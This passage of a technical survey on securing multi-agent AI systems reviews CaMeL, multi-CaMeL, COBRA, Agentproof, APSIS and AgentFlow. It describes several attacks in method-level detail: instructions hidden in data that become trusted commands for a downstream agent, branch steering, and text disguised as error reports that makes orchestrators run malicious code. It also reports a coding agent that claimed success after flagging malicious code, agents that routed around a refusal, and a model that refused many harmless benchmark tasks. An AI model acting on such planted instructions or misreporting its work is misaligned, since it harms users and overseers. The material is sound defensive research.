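Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether CaMeL still protects a system in which several agents, each running CaMeL, work together. Their test case is the same as the hiring example, except that the notification agent can also send email. They used GPT-5.2 for both models in every agent, and planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

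In an attack where the colleague is Hannah, the database agent's program fetches the records and returns them without passing them to its privileged model. The orchestrator's program stores the records in a variable and has its quarantined model summarise them, again without passing anything to its privileged model. It then sends the notification agent the fixed phrase "Send this summary to Hannah on Slack", followed by the summary, which contains the hidden instruction.

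The notification agent treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's request. Its privileged model therefore reads the whole message, including the hidden instruction, and writes a program to send a Slack message to Hannah and an email to the attacker.

The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs with and without the attack. Only the notification agent's program changed, and it also followed CaMeL's rules, because the agent planned it from a request it treated as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it boundary laundering when data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next agent.

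The permission table for the hiring example would have stopped this attack, because the notification agent has no email tool and can message only Hannah. But if the company later gives that agent an email tool to send interview invitations, the attack becomes possible even though nobody has changed the plan for the weekly summary.

Protecting each agent separately still has some value. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested OMNI-Leak, an attack in which public data makes a database agent query a private database. With CaMeL on every agent, the attack failed in all five trials and harmless queries still worked. The attack depends on changing the plan of the agent that reads the data, which CaMeL was designed to prevent.

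### Why security does not compose

Peters-Gill and colleagues also give a general argument about systems of the form $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{A}, H, \mathcal{T})$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tools, and $H$ a tree that shows which agent may call which. A parent agent calls a sub-agent the same way it calls a tool, and the sub-agent treats its parent as its user.

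An agent or system has control-flow integrity if it follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches that depend on tool results, but every branch must be in the plan from the start.

The claim is that if a system has at least two agents, and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, then the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property. The proof needs an "expressivity assumption", which has two parts:

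- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some instruction makes it call the first and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first result. Sub-agents count as tools here, and the two tools may be the same one.

Let $A$ be the agent with the untrusted tool. If $A$ has a sub-agent, then by the second part of the assumption, some instruction makes $A$ call the tool and then give the sub-agent an instruction that depends on the result. The sub-agent then makes its plan from untrusted data.

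If $A$ has no sub-agent, it must have a parent. The parent can ask $A$ to use the tool and return the result, then call $A$ again with an instruction based on that result. On the second call, $A$ itself makes a plan from untrusted data. In the hiring example, the orchestrator might ask the database agent for the applications and then ask it to look up the previous employers named in them. The attack therefore does not need a notification agent.

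The claim is only that some instruction exposes the system, not necessarily the recruiter's. Under this claim, any plan that depends on untrusted text is a failure, even if the text contains no attack. The assumption seems reasonable for agents that write to each other in free text, but it does not hold for an orchestrator that can only choose from a list of fixed commands.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

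The repair, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call multi-CaMeL, divides each message to a sub-agent into two parts. In simplified code, the orchestrator's call changes from the first form to the second:

```
notification_agent(
    message = "Send this summary to Hannah on Slack: " + summary)

notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the stored summary to Hannah on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary})
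```

The notification agent's privileged model reads only the `message`. It receives the name of a variable, `summary`, and writes a program that fetches the variable's contents and sends them to Hannah. Hannah still receives the hidden instruction as part of the text, but no planning model reads it.

The interpreter enforces the separation between the two parts, because the orchestrator's model might put the summary into the message even if told not to. The `message` must not depend on any tool's output, and every value in `variables` must keep its record of origin when it passes to another agent.

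The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. The orchestrator's plan depends only on the recruiter's request, so its instructions and the plans that sub-agents make from them also depend only on that request. Replacing each call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's plan gives a single plan for the whole system, fixed by trusted information. Under this rule, untrusted data can still affect the arguments of a call, but not the instruction.

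The second rule is for policies about data. If the company bans sending applicants' data outside the firm, the notification agent can apply the ban only if the summary still carries a label showing where its data came from.

The argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but the current one does not. For example, a program might set a note to "no visa needed" and change it only if a cover letter mentions a visa. If no letter does, the interpreter treats the note as trusted, although its value depends on what the letters say, and the note could then enter an instruction. An applicant would control only which of two prepared phrases appears here, but Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that the flaw can break their first rule.

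The guarantee also covers only tree-shaped systems, in which each sub-agent has one parent. When agents share a memory or message each other as equals, text can reach a planner by other routes.

### What the experiments found

To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. Pairing every task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 cases. They ran all of these for five models with no CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL.

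Dividing up the tools did not make the tasks noticeably harder. With no defence and no attack, the average success rate for the five models was about 68% on both benchmarks. (The paper gives averages of 71.0% and 71.7%, which do not match its own figures for the individual models.)

| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: separate CaMeL | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: separate CaMeL | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
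|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

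The "attacks" columns give the attack success rate, and the "tasks" columns give the share of harmless tasks completed when there was no attack.

Most of the security gain came from protecting each agent separately. The remaining 0.2% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745. All were cases of boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. Nine attacks are weak evidence for the size of the improvement, so the argument about instructions is a stronger reason to favor multi-CaMeL than the difference between 0.2% and 0.0%. Even with no successful attacks in 949 cases, the true rate for a given model could be as high as about 0.4%.

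The attack goals come from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents passed messages might succeed more often. The attack success rate against GPT-5.5 was 0% even without a defence, so its results cannot show whether either version of CaMeL helped. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

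Claude Fable 5's figures are also hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. The refusals may also have lowered the success rate of attacks against it, since an agent that declines a task is unlikely to be misled while doing it.

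None of the agents had data policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out because any choice would have been arbitrary and a failure of control-flow integrity was enough to prove their point. The experiment therefore tested whether attackers could add steps, not whether CaMeL's policies stop leaks through steps already in the plan. A simple ban on outside email would have stopped the attack on the applicants' data. A ban that depended on where the text came from would probably have failed with separate CaMeL, because the summary loses its label when it becomes part of an instruction.

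Peters-Gill and colleagues also used AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment, and found a large loss of usefulness. They removed 29 tasks that could not be completed as written, leaving 112. Separate CaMeL cut the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL cut it by a further 3.2. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points and a further 0.85.

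The paper describes the extra performance loss from multi-CaMeL as modest, which is fair for those two models on that benchmark. On MultiAgentDojo, however, GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points in total, and GPT-4.1 dropped from completing more than three quarters of the tasks to about a quarter. Stronger models generally lost less, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

Most failures happened because the program was complete before any data arrived. Sometimes only a tool's result showed that another step was needed, and the program had no such step. In other cases a sub-agent could not find the requested data and returned similar data, such as readings for another period, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

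Fixing the plan before any agent reads the data can also lead the model to invent content that should depend on that data. In one task, the user wanted feedback sent to two people, Dora and Eve, about their websites. One attack on this task tried to make the agents send someone a malicious link. With separate CaMeL, the orchestrator put the websites' text into its instruction to the Slack agent, which sent the link. Peters-Gill and colleagues present a multi-CaMeL run of the task, under a different attack, as both secure and successful. But the privileged model had written the feedback into its program before any agent visited the sites. It praised Dora's "clean design" and Eve's engaging posts, although Dora's page held little more than an email address and Eve's little more than a line about hiking.

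### Choosing among planned branches

Under control-flow integrity, untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches a run takes. Suppose the recruiter also asks the agents to invite everyone with five years' experience to an interview. The plan then needs a branch, and the quarantined model has to read each CV and answer whether the applicant qualifies. A hidden line in the CV can push it towards "yes". This attack, called branch steering, lets the applicant choose the outcome while the run stays within the plan.

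*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for every pop-up and failed click. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen while planning.

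Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own system. Nearly every plan for a web task includes a step for closing cookie notices, so they put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site, as the plan allowed. A policy on clicks would not help much, because the same action can close a window or confirm a payment.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, moved the check from the click to the network request it causes. In their system, COBRA, the planner sets limits for each branch before the run starts, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Software outside the models then blocks any request that breaks the current branch's limits.

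They also built a benchmark of 101 tasks. On the cases that ordinary agents could run, branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner and quarantined model. It never succeeded against COBRA, which wrongly flagged 4 of 138 harmless cases (about 3%). The 0% success rate deserves some caution because the same team designed the attacks and the defence, and the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if a forbidden request gets past the point where COBRA checks requests.

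COBRA would let the interview branch send invitations only through the company's own system, to addresses on file. It would not stop an applicant with two years' experience from claiming five and getting an interview, because that branch is meant to invite applicants.

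## Checking workflow graphs and source code before deployment

CaMeL and COBRA work with plans that a model writes for each run. In many other systems, developers write much of the plan in advance, using frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI to define the agents, steps and permitted transitions in code. A tool can check such a workflow before deployment and again after every code change.

### Extracting the graph

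Frameworks define the same workflow in different ways. In LangGraph, the developer adds every node and arrow with a separate line of code. In CrewAI, the developer supplies a list of tasks and chooses a sequential or hierarchical process, and the framework works out the order. In AutoGen, agents can take turns in a group chat, so the order of speakers determines the arrows. In Google's ADK, the developer nests agents inside sequences, loops and parallel blocks. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) provides an extractor for each of these four frameworks, so that one set of checks works on all of them.

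The extractors produce a graph

$$G = (V, E, \kappa_V, \kappa_E, T, v_0, V_f),$$

where $V$ is the set of nodes, $E$ the set of arrows, $v_0$ the single entry and $V_f$ the set of exits. The function $\kappa_V$ gives each node one of eight kinds: entry, exit, tool, language model, router, human, subgraph or passthrough. A router is a node that picks the next branch. The function $\kappa_E$ marks each arrow as direct, conditional, parallel or loop, and $T$ lists the tools that a tool node may call. Without these labels, a checker could not tell an approval by a person from any other step.

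Every later check depends on this extraction. If the extractor misses an arrow, a proof about the graph does not cover runs that take that arrow. When Xavier and colleagues tested the extractors on 27 cases, the extractors recovered every node and arrow. But the cases used simple stand-ins for framework objects, so they don't show how well the extractors handle the varied code that developers write.

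### Six checks on the graph

Agentproof runs six structural checks.

| Check | The graph passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | A path leads from the entry to every exit | An exit has no arrow into it |
| Reverse reachability | Every node that a run can reach has a path to some exit | Brainstorming agents take turns forever |
| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing arrow | A drafting step has no arrow to the sending step |
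| Router shape | Every arrow out of a router is conditional | A debate moderator has direct arrows |
| Human presence | At least one node is human | Nobody approves a new employee's accounts |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node lists at least one tool | A data-cleaning node has an empty list |

These are standard graph searches. In reverse reachability, for example, the program follows the arrows forward from the entry and records every node it reaches, then does the same backward from the exits. A run that enters a node in the first set but not in the second cannot reach an exit.

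When a check fails, Agentproof gives a witness, a path that leads to the fault. In one of its examples, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to routine emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The witness goes from the start through the classifier and the router to the drafting step, where the run gets stuck. A tester would find this fault only by sending a routine email.

### Can a run avoid the human?

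The human-presence check is weak because a workflow passes if it has a human node anywhere, even on a branch that never leads to the dangerous tool. In a stricter, optional check, the user lists the sensitive tools, and the program deletes every human node and its arrows, then searches from the entry. If the search reaches a sensitive tool, some path to that tool avoids human nodes. Otherwise, every path to the listed tools in the original graph goes through a human node.

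Suppose the hiring company adds a workflow that drafts interview invitations and emails them. A person reviews invitations for senior posts, but the workflow sends those for junior posts without review.

```
start --> draft --> router --(senior)--> human review --> send email --> end
                      |                                       ^
                      +---------------(junior)----------------+
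```

The company lists "send email" as sensitive, and the search goes as follows:

1. The program deletes "human review" and the arrows on either side of it.
2. From "start" it reaches "draft", and from "draft" it reaches "router".
3. The arrow for senior posts no longer exists, but the arrow for junior posts leads to "send email".

The workflow fails the check, as shown by the path start → draft → router → send email. If the company removes the arrow for junior posts, the search stops at the router and the workflow passes. The ordinary human-presence check passes both versions.

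The stricter check tests only whether a human node lies on the path, not what the person reviews. If the company moves the review before the drafting step, so that a manager approves the list of candidates, the workflow still passes because every path contains a human node, even though nobody reads the email before it goes out.

### Rules about order

Agentproof also has a small language for rules about the order of events. A rule can ban an event, require one event to follow another, or require it to follow within a fixed number of steps. The rule "after drafting an email, review must follow" looks like this:

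```
tool:draft_email -> F tool:human_review
```

The `F` stands for "at some future point". Agentproof compiles each rule into a finite automaton, the same kind of device as the two-state diagram for private data. This rule needs three states:

```
            draft                  draft again, no review
  IDLE  ------------->  WAITING  ------------------------->  VIOLATED
    ^                      |
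    +------- review -------+
```

To check the rule before any run, Agentproof searches the graph and the automaton together, tracking pairs of nodes and automaton states. The search starts at the entry with the automaton idle, follows every arrow, and updates the automaton at each node. If it never reaches a pair containing "violated", no path through the graph leads to that state. The invitation workflow has at most $6 \times 3 = 18$ pairs of nodes and states, so the search can cover every path without listing them all.

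If the drafting and review nodes produce the two events in the rule, the search reaches eight pairs:

| Node | State of the automaton after this node |
|---|---|
| Start | Idle |
| Draft | Waiting |
| Router | Waiting |
| Human review | Idle |
| Send email | Idle (senior) or waiting (junior) |
| End | Idle (senior) or waiting (junior) |

None of these pairs contains "violated", so the workflow passes. It passes even though nobody reviews invitations for junior posts, because the automaton reaches "violated" only when a second draft arrives before any review. If the workflow looped back from "send email" to "draft" for the next candidate, the search would find a violation along the path "start", "draft", "router", "send email", "draft".

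The gap exists because "a review eventually follows", like "Hannah eventually gets her summary", is not a safety property. Agentproof therefore checks that a review comes before the next draft, a related rule that can fail at a specific step. A rule with a step limit is closer to what the company wants. If a review must follow within two steps of the draft, the path for junior posts fails when it reaches "send email". But if a developer adds a formatting step before the review, the path for senior posts fails too, even though it still includes a review.

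Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 rules of this kind and could express them all in the language. They acknowledge this is weak evidence, because they designed the language and chose the rules themselves. They also generated 180 random traces. The graph search found every breach of the "banned" and "must follow" rules that appeared in the traces, plus one missing review on a path that none of the traces took. It may also report paths that no real run would take, since it treats every branch as possible.

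### How common the faults are

To test the structural checks, Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no run could reach, one had a router with the wrong kind of arrow, and one had a tool node with no tools. Ten had no human node.

The results show that Agentproof finds typical mistakes, which Xavier and colleagues included on purpose. As they acknowledge, the share of faulty workflows therefore does not measure how common such workflows are in practice.

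The figure of ten also depends on which workflows need a human, since some were low-risk. The paper reports 75% precision for this check, with one false positive. That implies three clear violations and leaves six cases that the team considered arguable.

Detection of human nodes is probably the weakest part of the tool. In LangGraph, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in a node's name. It would mistake a node called "manager_approval" for a language model and raise a false alarm. More seriously, it would count a model step called "humanize_reply" as a person, so the strict check would delete that step and might pass a workflow that nobody reviews. Xavier and colleagues also want Agentproof to catch attackers who can edit workflow files, but such attackers can choose the node names. The researchers plan to look for the markers that LangGraph uses to pause a run, which would be more reliable.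 Explicit labels from developers would be more reliable still, if developers added them.

Bug reports give a better idea of the faults that developers run into. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as workflow bugs. Only about a quarter of these bugs were visible in the shape of the graph. (This doesn't show how many workflows are faulty either, because nobody files a report about a workflow that works.)

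The other three quarters depend on how individual steps behave. In an example that NVIDIA supplied with its agent toolkit, several steps summarised documents in parallel and wrote to the same shared list. The code did not specify how to merge simultaneous writes, so one summary could silently overwrite another, or the run could crash. If the hiring company split its applications between two agents in this way, half the candidates might disappear from the summary, and checking the arrows in the workflow graph would not reveal the fault.

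APSIS, Chen and colleagues' checker, therefore adds labels for behaviour, such as whether a step needs a certain input and how a shared field merges writes. One of its rules flags any coordinator that has its own tools. The orchestrator in the hiring example would pass this rule, since it only assigns work and writes the summary.

Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 bugs, each with a faulty and a corrected version of the workflow. It detected 84% of the bugs and wrongly flagged 8% of the corrected versions. Without the behavioural rules, it detected only 50%. The frameworks' own validators detected none. Three language models asked to review the same workflows detected 77% to 88%, but they also flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected versions, so a developer could not rely on their warnings. Chen and colleagues excluded bugs that leave no sign in the workflow as written, so the 84% does not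 apply to those.

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in public projects, and the maintainers have confirmed or fixed all of them. One workflow, for example, returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. Most of the bugs are ordinary mistakes that no attacker caused, but they still matter for security because a skipped reviewer or a missing loop limit removes a protection that the company thinks it has.

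### Following data from prompt to tool

Agentproof's graph shows which steps can follow each other, but not what information passes between them. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, describe a tool that traces both. AgentFlow reads source code and builds a dependency graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and policies (such as a rule that a person must approve an email). It has three kinds of edges:

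- Component edges link an agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory, and link a policy to whatever it protects.
- Control-flow edges show what may run next, such as a tool call or a handover to another agent. If a policy protects the call, the path goes through the policy's node.
- Data-flow edges show where information may travel: from prompts to agents, from agents to tools and back, between agents, and in and out of memory.

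In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand over to an operations agent, which has an email tool. The two agents also share a saved session. A conventional code analyser would miss the connection between the web search and the email because no function in the program calls both. The connection comes only from how the framework interprets lists of tools and handovers. AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks. Its graph shows that a search result can reach the research agent, pass to the operations agent and end up in an email, and that an approval policy applies before the email is sent.

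The component edges also give an inventory like the permission table for the hiring example. In a test on 100 projects, AgentFlow found 403 links between agents and their tools, while three existing inventory programs found none. A reviewer could compare such an inventory with the permissions the company meant to grant.

The main security search looks for prompt-to-tool risks. It reports a prompt $p$, an agent $a$ and a sensitive tool $c$ if

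$$p \leadsto_{\text{data}} a, \qquad a \leadsto_{\text{ctrl}} c \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a, c) \in E_{\text{arg}}.$$

Information from the prompt can reach the agent, which can reach the tool and supplies its arguments. As defined, the search treats an approval policy as just another node on the path and does not exclude tools that need approval, so a report does not mean that approval is missing.

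Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, of which 3,823 used LangChain or LangGraph. It found risks in 238 projects (4.4%), with 4,357 separate findings. In 129 of the 238, a tool in the project could send something outside the program. In 74 a tool had access to files, in 42 it could query a database, and in 41 it could run commands or code. Some projects fall into more than one group. On a server with 128 processor cores, the median analysis took 14.17 seconds and 95% took no more than 163.54 seconds.

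Two members of the team then read the source code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73, a precision of 73%. The share of the 238 projects that are vulnerable may be different, because projects had 18 findings on average and some may account for many of the errors. In 25 of the 27 rejected reports, AgentFlow had traced the path correctly, but the reviewers considered the tool at the end harmless. Thirteen of these tools only read files, seven only read from a database and five were restricted calculators.

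Dismissing read-only tools as harmless seems too lenient for multi-agent systems, because the risk of reading data depends on where the data can go next. The database agent in the hiring example has read-only access, and a leak of applicants' data would start with that kind of query.

The reviewers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine missed risks. Custom command wrappers and tools attached while the program runs were among the main causes. The share of all risks that AgentFlow misses is unknown, because the paper does not give the total number of unreported agents with powerful tools. If there are many, nine missed risks per 100 agents could add up to more risks than the tool found.

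AgentFlow treats a tool as a single node, so checking the code inside the tool requires another program. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes one that recognises tool functions and traces their inputs to dangerous operations in the same function, such as running a system command. The program assigns lower confidence to a finding when it detects a safeguard. The safeguards it accepts include checks on a value's type, but these would not stop a harmful command, because a harmful command is a text string like any other.

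A path from an input to a dangerous operation does not prove that there is a vulnerability. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, scanned 67 projects and found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that an outside value could influence 41% of them, and a visible safeguard for 13%. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another awaited disclosure. The other 20 were not classed as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or the conditions of use. The 22 were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviours are vulnerabilities. They are still a reason for caution about AgentFlow's 73 confirmed reports, which Wang and colleagues confirmed by reading code and do not report exploiting.

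### Testing unsafe workflows before deployment

Running a suspicious workflow in a safe environment gives stronger evidence than reading its code. Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, made an early attempt to automate this by giving the job to the agent's own orchestrator. The orchestrator already has descriptions of the tools, can write plans that use them and has permission to run them. AgentGuard works in four phases:

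1. The orchestrator lists combinations of tool calls that could do harm, even if each call is harmless on its own.
2. It writes a test for each combination, runs it, and checks whether the harm occurs, for example whether a protected file changed.
3. A second agent writes rules to block the harmful combinations. (In the prototype, the same model did this job.)
4. The orchestrator repeats the tests with the rules in force.

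Chen and Cong built the prototype at a hackathon and tested it on one coding agent, Aider, with GPT-4o. The model at first refused to list unsafe workflows, so they also gave it the role of an expert in the task. It then invented tools that the agent did not have, such as a program for logging in to other computers. It did this less after they made it list the agent's real tools first. Most of the tests it wrote ran without errors.

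The rules for blocking harm were the weak point. Very few of them worked, though the paper gives no counts. The rules used SELinux, a system that controls which programs may access which files on a Linux computer. GPT-4o often wrote rules for a category such as "sensitive files" without creating the category or assigning any files to it, so the rules could not take effect. Newer models would probably write better rules.

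A more basic limit is that Chen and Cong assume an honest and cooperative orchestrator. An orchestrator already under an attacker's control could leave out the most dangerous workflow. An honest one can also miss dangers, and its report would look the same.

Later work has kept parts of this approach. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) also has a language model list harmful combinations of tool calls. The model writes general descriptions first and concrete tests second, because there are fewer descriptions to search. Asking for chains of different lengths made the tests more varied. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs) to workflows with several tools. Wang and colleagues suggest using AgentFlow's graph to find suspicious paths and a fuzzer to try to make the program follow them.

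### What the code does not contain

The code contains the prompts and the permitted steps, but not what the model will write. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a way to prove that each step in a workflow has what it needs before it starts. The proof assumes that every model step meets its specification whenever its inputs meet their requirements. In the hiring example, the specification might require a fair summary of the applications. A hidden line in a CV can make the summary unfair, but the proof would not detect this because it assumes the summary is fair.

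Agents added during a run are also missing from the code. If APSIS can list all the possible next steps, it accounts for each of them; otherwise it treats the connection as unsafe. An orchestrator that creates new sub-agents would therefore probably always trigger a warning, which is correct but gives the developer little help. AgentFlow tends to miss risks instead, and tools attached during the run were among the causes.

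The code often leaves out what an agent's credentials allow. Cui's analysis found no explicit information about privileges for any of the 23,866 operations. The code that sends the summary to Hannah looks the same whether the Slack credentials let the agent message only her or everyone in the company, so a reviewer has to check the Slack settings.

Remote agents and tools are even harder to check because their code is on someone else's computer. In AgentFlow's example, the email tool runs on a separate server, and the program being checked contains only the tool's label, address and approval setting. A checker can establish which data may go to that server and whether a person must approve it first. But the server's operator can change the tool after the check without any change to the company's own code.

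## Experiments on trust and permissions between agents

The hiring workflow's code lets the orchestrator act on whatever the database agent sends back, and checking the code cannot show whether that reply will be true. Researchers have therefore tested how orchestrators respond to false reports and which permissions limit the damage when an orchestrator acts on one.

### False reports from genuine sub-agents

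In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (March 2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The result is early, and the four models they used are now old. In AutoGen they tried three ways of choosing the next agent: the Magentic-One orchestrator, which keeps a written record of progress; the Selector orchestrator, which keeps no such record; and round-robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order.

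The user made an ordinary request, such as asking what a file or web page contained. The file or page held text disguised as an error report, which steered the system towards running the attacker's code. The agents were not malicious, and the attacker could not message them directly. To count successful attacks, the team changed the code-execution agent so that it wrote a marker to a file instead of running the code.

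The table gives the attack success rate for a malicious web page, with about 60 trials for each combination.

| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round-robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

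The paper's summary gives averages of 45% to 64%, but its averages for AutoGen match the paper's figures for local files. The web figures above average 67% to 77% for the three AutoGen orchestrators. The rates also depend heavily on how the text arrives. Against MetaGPT with GPT-4o, 90% of the attacks from web pages succeeded, but only 8% of those from local files did.

The two OpenAI models resisted openly harmful requests much better than the two Gemini models, but this did little to protect the systems that used them. When the user asked outright for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o never ran it, while GPT-4o-mini ran it in 6% of trials, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 37% and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 41%. Injection texts from earlier research, which mostly tell a model to ignore its instructions, succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

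Triedman and colleagues explain this by separating data, which is the content the user asked for, from metadata, which is information about how the work is going, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator uses metadata to choose the next step, and it is useful partly because it can change course after an error. But the frameworks could not reliably distinguish a real tool error from text in a file that looked like one. Once the file agent passed that text on, the orchestrator received it as a report from one of its own sub-agents. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, because a stranger's request was carried out with the code agent's authority. Multi-CaMeL addresses the same weakness by using separate channels for instructions and data.

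The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate it because no comparison had a single agent read the same text. Some of the success may have come from more convincing wording rather than from passing the text through a sub-agent.

A warning or refusal from one agent did not always stop the system from running malicious code. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the agent to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the code, but another agent wrote a similar program and a third ran it.

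The round-robin orchestrator calls agents in a fixed order that a reviewer could check before execution, yet the attack worked as well against it as against the other orchestrators. Static validation of the order does little to protect a system if its code agent may run any code.

Later experiments have used newer models but different attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted nearly all. Those attacks came from a general benchmark for prompt injection, so the results do not show how often a false error report would succeed today.

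### How labels affect an orchestrator's choices

Newer models still have trouble weighing reports from sub-agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* examines what happens when sub-agents disagree and each has a label describing its underlying model. Orchestrators often receive such labels, and an attacker can forge them.

Each task in the TrustFork benchmark has an orchestrator and four sub-agents. One sub-agent has private instructions to ignore a risk, carry out an attack or seek more authority, while the other three work for the user. In one task, the user wants to free disk space with an installed cleaning program that deletes every cache directory.

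The team combined 30 such scenarios with 63 settings to make 1,890 tasks. The settings varied the risky sub-agent's goal, the number of sub-agents the orchestrator had to consult, and the labels. A label could give the model's name, its tier (frontier or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the same family as the orchestrator's model. Each kind of label was true in some tasks and swapped in others, and some tasks had no labels.

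Eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, each ran under up to three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and sub-agents), for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. Another language model scored the runs. On the 96 runs that experts also scored, its scores agreed well with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.74 on three of the main measures (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

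The main effects of swapping the labels, for the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, were:

| Label | Measure | True label | Swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator receives the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | The risky response governs what the agents do | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model | The risky sub-agent gets work to do | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | The orchestrator calls the risky sub-agent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
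| Tier | The risky sub-agent carries out the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

Labels had a large effect on which agents the orchestrator consulted and a smaller effect on the final outcome. Differences between the models may explain part of these effects. Each task used one of four line-ups of sub-agents, and in the paper's worked examples the line-up changed along with the label. If this also happened in the tasks behind the totals, the totals do not measure the effect of the label alone.

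In the paper's experiments, orchestrators acted on the risky response in an average of 72% of the runs in which another sub-agent had contradicted it. Rates across the 16 systems ranged from 48% to 100%. The risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 runs, a small part of the total. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest rate, 100%, but one of the lowest scores for harm at the end of the run. A company that looked only at final outcomes could therefore miss this weakness in how the system makes decisions.

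Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four sub-agents roughly halved how often it adopted unsafe advice (from 63.8% to 33.5%), but reduced the share of runs in which the risk spread by only five percentage points. In tasks where one response recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available 84% of the time but decided the outcome only 25% of the time.

The timing of a correction mattered more. When all four sub-agents had replied and the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it corrected itself after that action. Corrections from a different model family were also more effective. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response after 3.3% of them, compared with 24.0% of corrections from the same family. This is a reason to run a reviewing agent on a different model, and it fits the earlier concern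 that two agents running the same model provide weak separation of duty.

The team then tried three defences with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, had the software prove that the labels were genuine, or forced a check before any change to the workspace. The table gives the harm score at the end of the run, where higher is worse.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
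|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
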